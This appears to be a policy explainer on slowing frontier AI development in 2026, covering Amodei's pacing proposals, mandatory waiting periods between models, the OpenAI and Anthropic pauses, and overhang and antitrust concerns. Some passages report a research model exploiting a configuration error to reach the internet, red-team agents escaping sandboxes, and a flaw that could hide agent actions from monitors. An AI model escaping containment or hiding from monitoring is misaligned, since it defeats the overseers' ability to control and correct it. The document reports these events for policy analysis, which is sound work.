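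A more useful measure would compare how long researchers take to fix a newly discovered failure with how long the company takes to build its next model. The fix would have to work on tests that researchers didn't use to develop it. If fixes take 30 days and a new model comes every 60, the fix can be ready for the next model. If a new model comes every 10 days, the failure could appear in two or three more models before anyone can correct it.

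Researchers could also train a model to have a secret goal, or put an error into a study, and measure how often the automated researchers and the people checking their work find the planted flaw. If they found 80% of the flaws in one generation of models and 50% of equally serious ones in the next, oversight would be falling behind even if every published benchmark had improved. This would test some of the judgement that the 2026 experiments left out, but only on flaws somebody had thought to plant.

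No developer appears to publish a measure that compares the pace of alignment research with that of capability research. Anthropic publishes alignment results for its models, but its figure for the share of research that Claude leads, 26%, covers its AI research as a whole. Chan and colleagues call companies' reporting on automated research incomplete and uneven. The division of computing power between alignment and capability research, which METR had hoped to check at Anthropic, also remains private.

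## What would slowing down achieve?

If people take longer to check and repair a model than a company takes to build the next one, the company can speed up the checks or slow down the building. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of the building, but only for weeks at a time.

A company can slow down by holding back a release, stopping training, or restricting how much AI contributes to its own research, and each option leaves different dangers in place.

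| What slows down | What people gain | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Time to test a model before customers and criminals can use it | Internal use, training of successors, and the risk of theft or escape |
| Training | Time before a more capable model exists | Use and misuse of existing models, better scaffolding, and research on new methods |
| AI's work on AI research | Time to study a model before it helps build the next one | Releases, misuse, and research by people and older models |

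Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the idea of slowing down, but he meant slowing releases. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about a takeoff driven by internal deployment, and doing so for long could widen the gap between the models companies have and the ones outsiders have seen.

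### Amodei's plan

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, with a way to verify that everyone complied, as Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected* reported. The same month, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

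By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites AI's growing role in building AI and the Hugging Face break-in as the two reasons. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm that they have done so. The essay links to an open letter that AI company employees published in July.

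His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines training as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
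3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify them.

Embedded evaluators would gain time by starting work before a model was finished. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Infobae points out that letting outsiders observe development is not the same as slowing it down, and this was the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone.

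Amodei believes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

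Suppose the critical level is two years away at the present pace. Developers would have to cut the pace by a third to gain one year, and halve it to gain two. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace has doubled since October 2025, in which case halving it would return the company to roughly its speed at that time.

### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a possible US law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and some form of pacing.

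The speed limit is a waiting period during which a new frontier model may not help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. A partisan account of the essay, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), adds that Anthropic exempts safety work and that an agency could extend the wait under the proposed law.

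The wait is more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile than the reactor control rod Amodei compares it to, because it lengthens each round of improvement without reducing how much the round achieves. The table assumes that each round depends on the newest model and nobody makes progress during the wait.

| Length of a round now | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
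| 90 days | 104 days | 150 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days | 97 days |

The rule has the most effect when rounds are short. If each round takes 90 days, a 14-day wait reduces the number of rounds per year by about 13%. If each takes seven days, the same wait reduces the number by two-thirds, and a 60-day wait reduces it by about 90%. A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time, which, by Ord's theorem, rules out infinite growth.

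In practice the effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. A company might also improve its model in steps so small that no version clearly counted as a new frontier model. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each version with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

Fourteen days is about as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, and half of the four weeks (20 business days) in the EU code. Sixty days would leave time for a review of that length and for some repairs afterwards.

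### What governments could require

Chan and colleagues first suggest that companies report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Reporting would not slow AI development by itself, but officials could use these figures to estimate the returns to research effort and notice an acceleration early. Ord also proposes that developers report their generation times, which would show whether a waiting period was lengthening them.

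Chan and colleagues also suggest limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had earlier suggested a yearly limit of this kind, in a passage quoted in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Such a limit is the most direct way to keep progress slow enough for reviewers to follow, but it requires measuring that progress. If the law allowed 1.5 times the old pace, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's speed-up would mean the company could be anywhere from comfortably within the limit to almost double it.

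Governments could work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads in an emergency without shutting down everything else. Chan and colleagues stress that officials have to prepare such measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

### What the pauses of 2026 did

| Company | What it held back | Length | Outcome |
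|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October |
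| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Still in force on 30 November |

The August pause was narrow. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its models' activity.

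Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring system. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches. OpenAI took nine days to trace an earlier attack to its own agents, so responding within an hour would be a large improvement, if the system works as planned.

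The pause did not fix every security weakness. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training.

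AI did much of the searching, which helps explain how OpenAI did so much in 11 days. But outsiders have to take some of the repairs on trust. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that neither had verified the fixes.

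Anthropic says no incident prompted its training delay. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Standard. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

Most of the completed work the two companies have described concerns security and monitoring, which limit the damage a misaligned model can do but don't make it aligned. The delays are also short compared with Amodei's goal, since it would take almost nine six-week delays to gain a year.

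### Promises kept and dropped

Anthropic gave evaluators access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls this an excellent commitment but says neither company has delivered full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show how much an exception for trade secrets can matter.

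Other commitments have weakened. Anthropic's current scaling policy no longer contains a unilateral promise to slow or stop if the company can't show that the risks are under control, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. By November, Amodei had come out against broad federal preemption and wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. OpenAI still says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and its 2026 pauses are some evidence that it means this.

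Both companies kept releasing models after September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager: "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is consistent with the essay, but the continued releases make the effect of pacing hard for outsiders to see.

### Would rivals catch up?

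Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI research that Chan and colleagues cite. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. A company that stopped alone for a year would probably fall behind the frontier, and its caution would then affect only its own models.

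This objection is strong against a long pause by one company but weaker against a rule for every American developer, which would leave their relative positions much the same. The remaining worry is China. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests if what matters is whether Chinese companies would push the frontier much further, rather than just reach it. Nobody has tested this, but following is usually easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works.

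Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips while also negotiating with China on safety. These aims are in tension. The Observer article says China has voiced concern that the American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up. Still, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and China already requires security assessments for certain generative AI services. China's rules focus more on content and social stability, so they could not serve as a safety agreement as they stand, but both sides are familiar with checks before deployment.

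Any agreement would need verification, since each side would gain by cheating. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare the tools before they know whether they will need them.

### Would a pause make the next jump larger?

Factories keep making chips during a pause in AI training. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new computing power in one training run and make a bigger jump in capability than they would have made in any single step without the pause. Researchers call the unused capacity a compute overhang.

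A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* estimates how much time a pause would gain. Suppose half of AI progress comes from better hardware and half from better algorithms, and a six-month pause stops only the work on algorithms. When the pause ends, the hardware improvements made during it would produce three months' worth of progress at once. People would get six extra months with today's models but lose three months with the more advanced ones, a net gain of three months.

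Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful a month of safety work is now compared with later. If a month with the later models is more than twice as useful as a month with today's, the pause does harm. Another commenter guesses that time during a takeoff is ten times as useful for alignment research as time before it.

This reasoning supports an early start. In 2023, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and the takeoff to be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case without fully endorsing it. Only a few companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most openly concerned about safety, so they might coordinate more easily than a larger group would later. There were also fewer spare chips that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. With continuous progress, developers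 could use each model to help align a slightly better one, and governments could respond to systems that already existed.

The argument is weakest in its assumption that starting early makes the takeoff slow. One reply to the essay objects that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The early start has now happened, and the conditions that were supposed to make it safe no longer fully hold. Chinese companies publish strong open models, and METR's findings suggest that progress at one leading company has sped up.

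The argument also supports slowing down now. It depends on time being most valuable during a takeoff, and on the leading developers slowing down once tests reveal dangerous abilities. Somebody who opposed a pause in 2023 for these reasons could consistently support one in 2026, as Amodei does.

The risk of a jump depends on how the slowdown ends. A complete halt to large training runs until a fixed date would build up the most unused computing power, which developers could then use all at once. Under a permanent waiting period or a yearly limit on progress, developers would keep training and use new chips as they arrived. Governments could also slow the supply of chips, which may be easier to control than software because chip production relies on a fragile chain of suppliers in several countries.

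### Who pays, and who sets the pace?

If AI can save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. Amodei says his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. How many more people would die depends on what slows down. A waiting period for AI research would still let doctors and biologists use every existing model, whereas a hold on releases would keep the best ones from them. Much medical progress also depends on laboratory work and clinical trials, so delaying AI by a year might delay a cure by less than a year.

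Rules could also protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the version of this argument that critics favour most in response to the November essay. Freedom Bunker reports his view that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shape the rules and keep others out. Other critics said Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. In its share prospectus, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October and described it as a measure against theft of the model's weights. That supports the security explanation, but the prospectus is the company's own account.

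Chan and colleagues would put the strictest requirements on companies at the frontier or above some threshold of ability in AI research. Most small firms would be spared these requirements, but a start-up that reached the frontier would still have to meet them.

An agreement between the companies themselves could conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back better products. Amodei accepts that the US government would have to grant an antitrust exemption before companies could coordinate on pace, and Mark Zuckerberg has said AI companies should police themselves without forming a cartel. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of this problem because each company would be obeying the government rather than its competitors.

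Slowing down would also give the government more power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let officials slow every company except a favoured one. A fixed 60-day wait for every company leaves little room for favouritism, but letting an agency extend the wait leaves more.

For now, such a law looks unlikely in the United States. President Trump dismissed the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the Observer article describes Congress as split. The accord that companies signed at the White House that month is voluntary.

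### Making the time count

A delay helps oversight only if somebody uses it for work that would otherwise have come too late. The company should therefore say in advance what it has to finish before it resumes, and keep waiting if it fails. OpenAI came close to this in September, when it attacked its own defences and repaired them before it resumed training. A stronger version would let METR or another outsider repeat the attacks before training resumed. thezvi doubts that audits will have any "teeth" unless it is clear who judges the results.

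The length of the delay also has to suit the work. Two weeks is enough for a short outside evaluation, and OpenAI's experience suggests that AI agents can find many security flaws in that time. Six weeks might be enough to fix a known alignment failure, test the fix on fresh cases and plant faults to see whether the monitors catch them. The trial of beginners in a biology laboratory took most of a year from start to published result. A comparable test of a new model would therefore need the kind of time Amodei asks for in his essay, rather than the 14 days his company has adopted.
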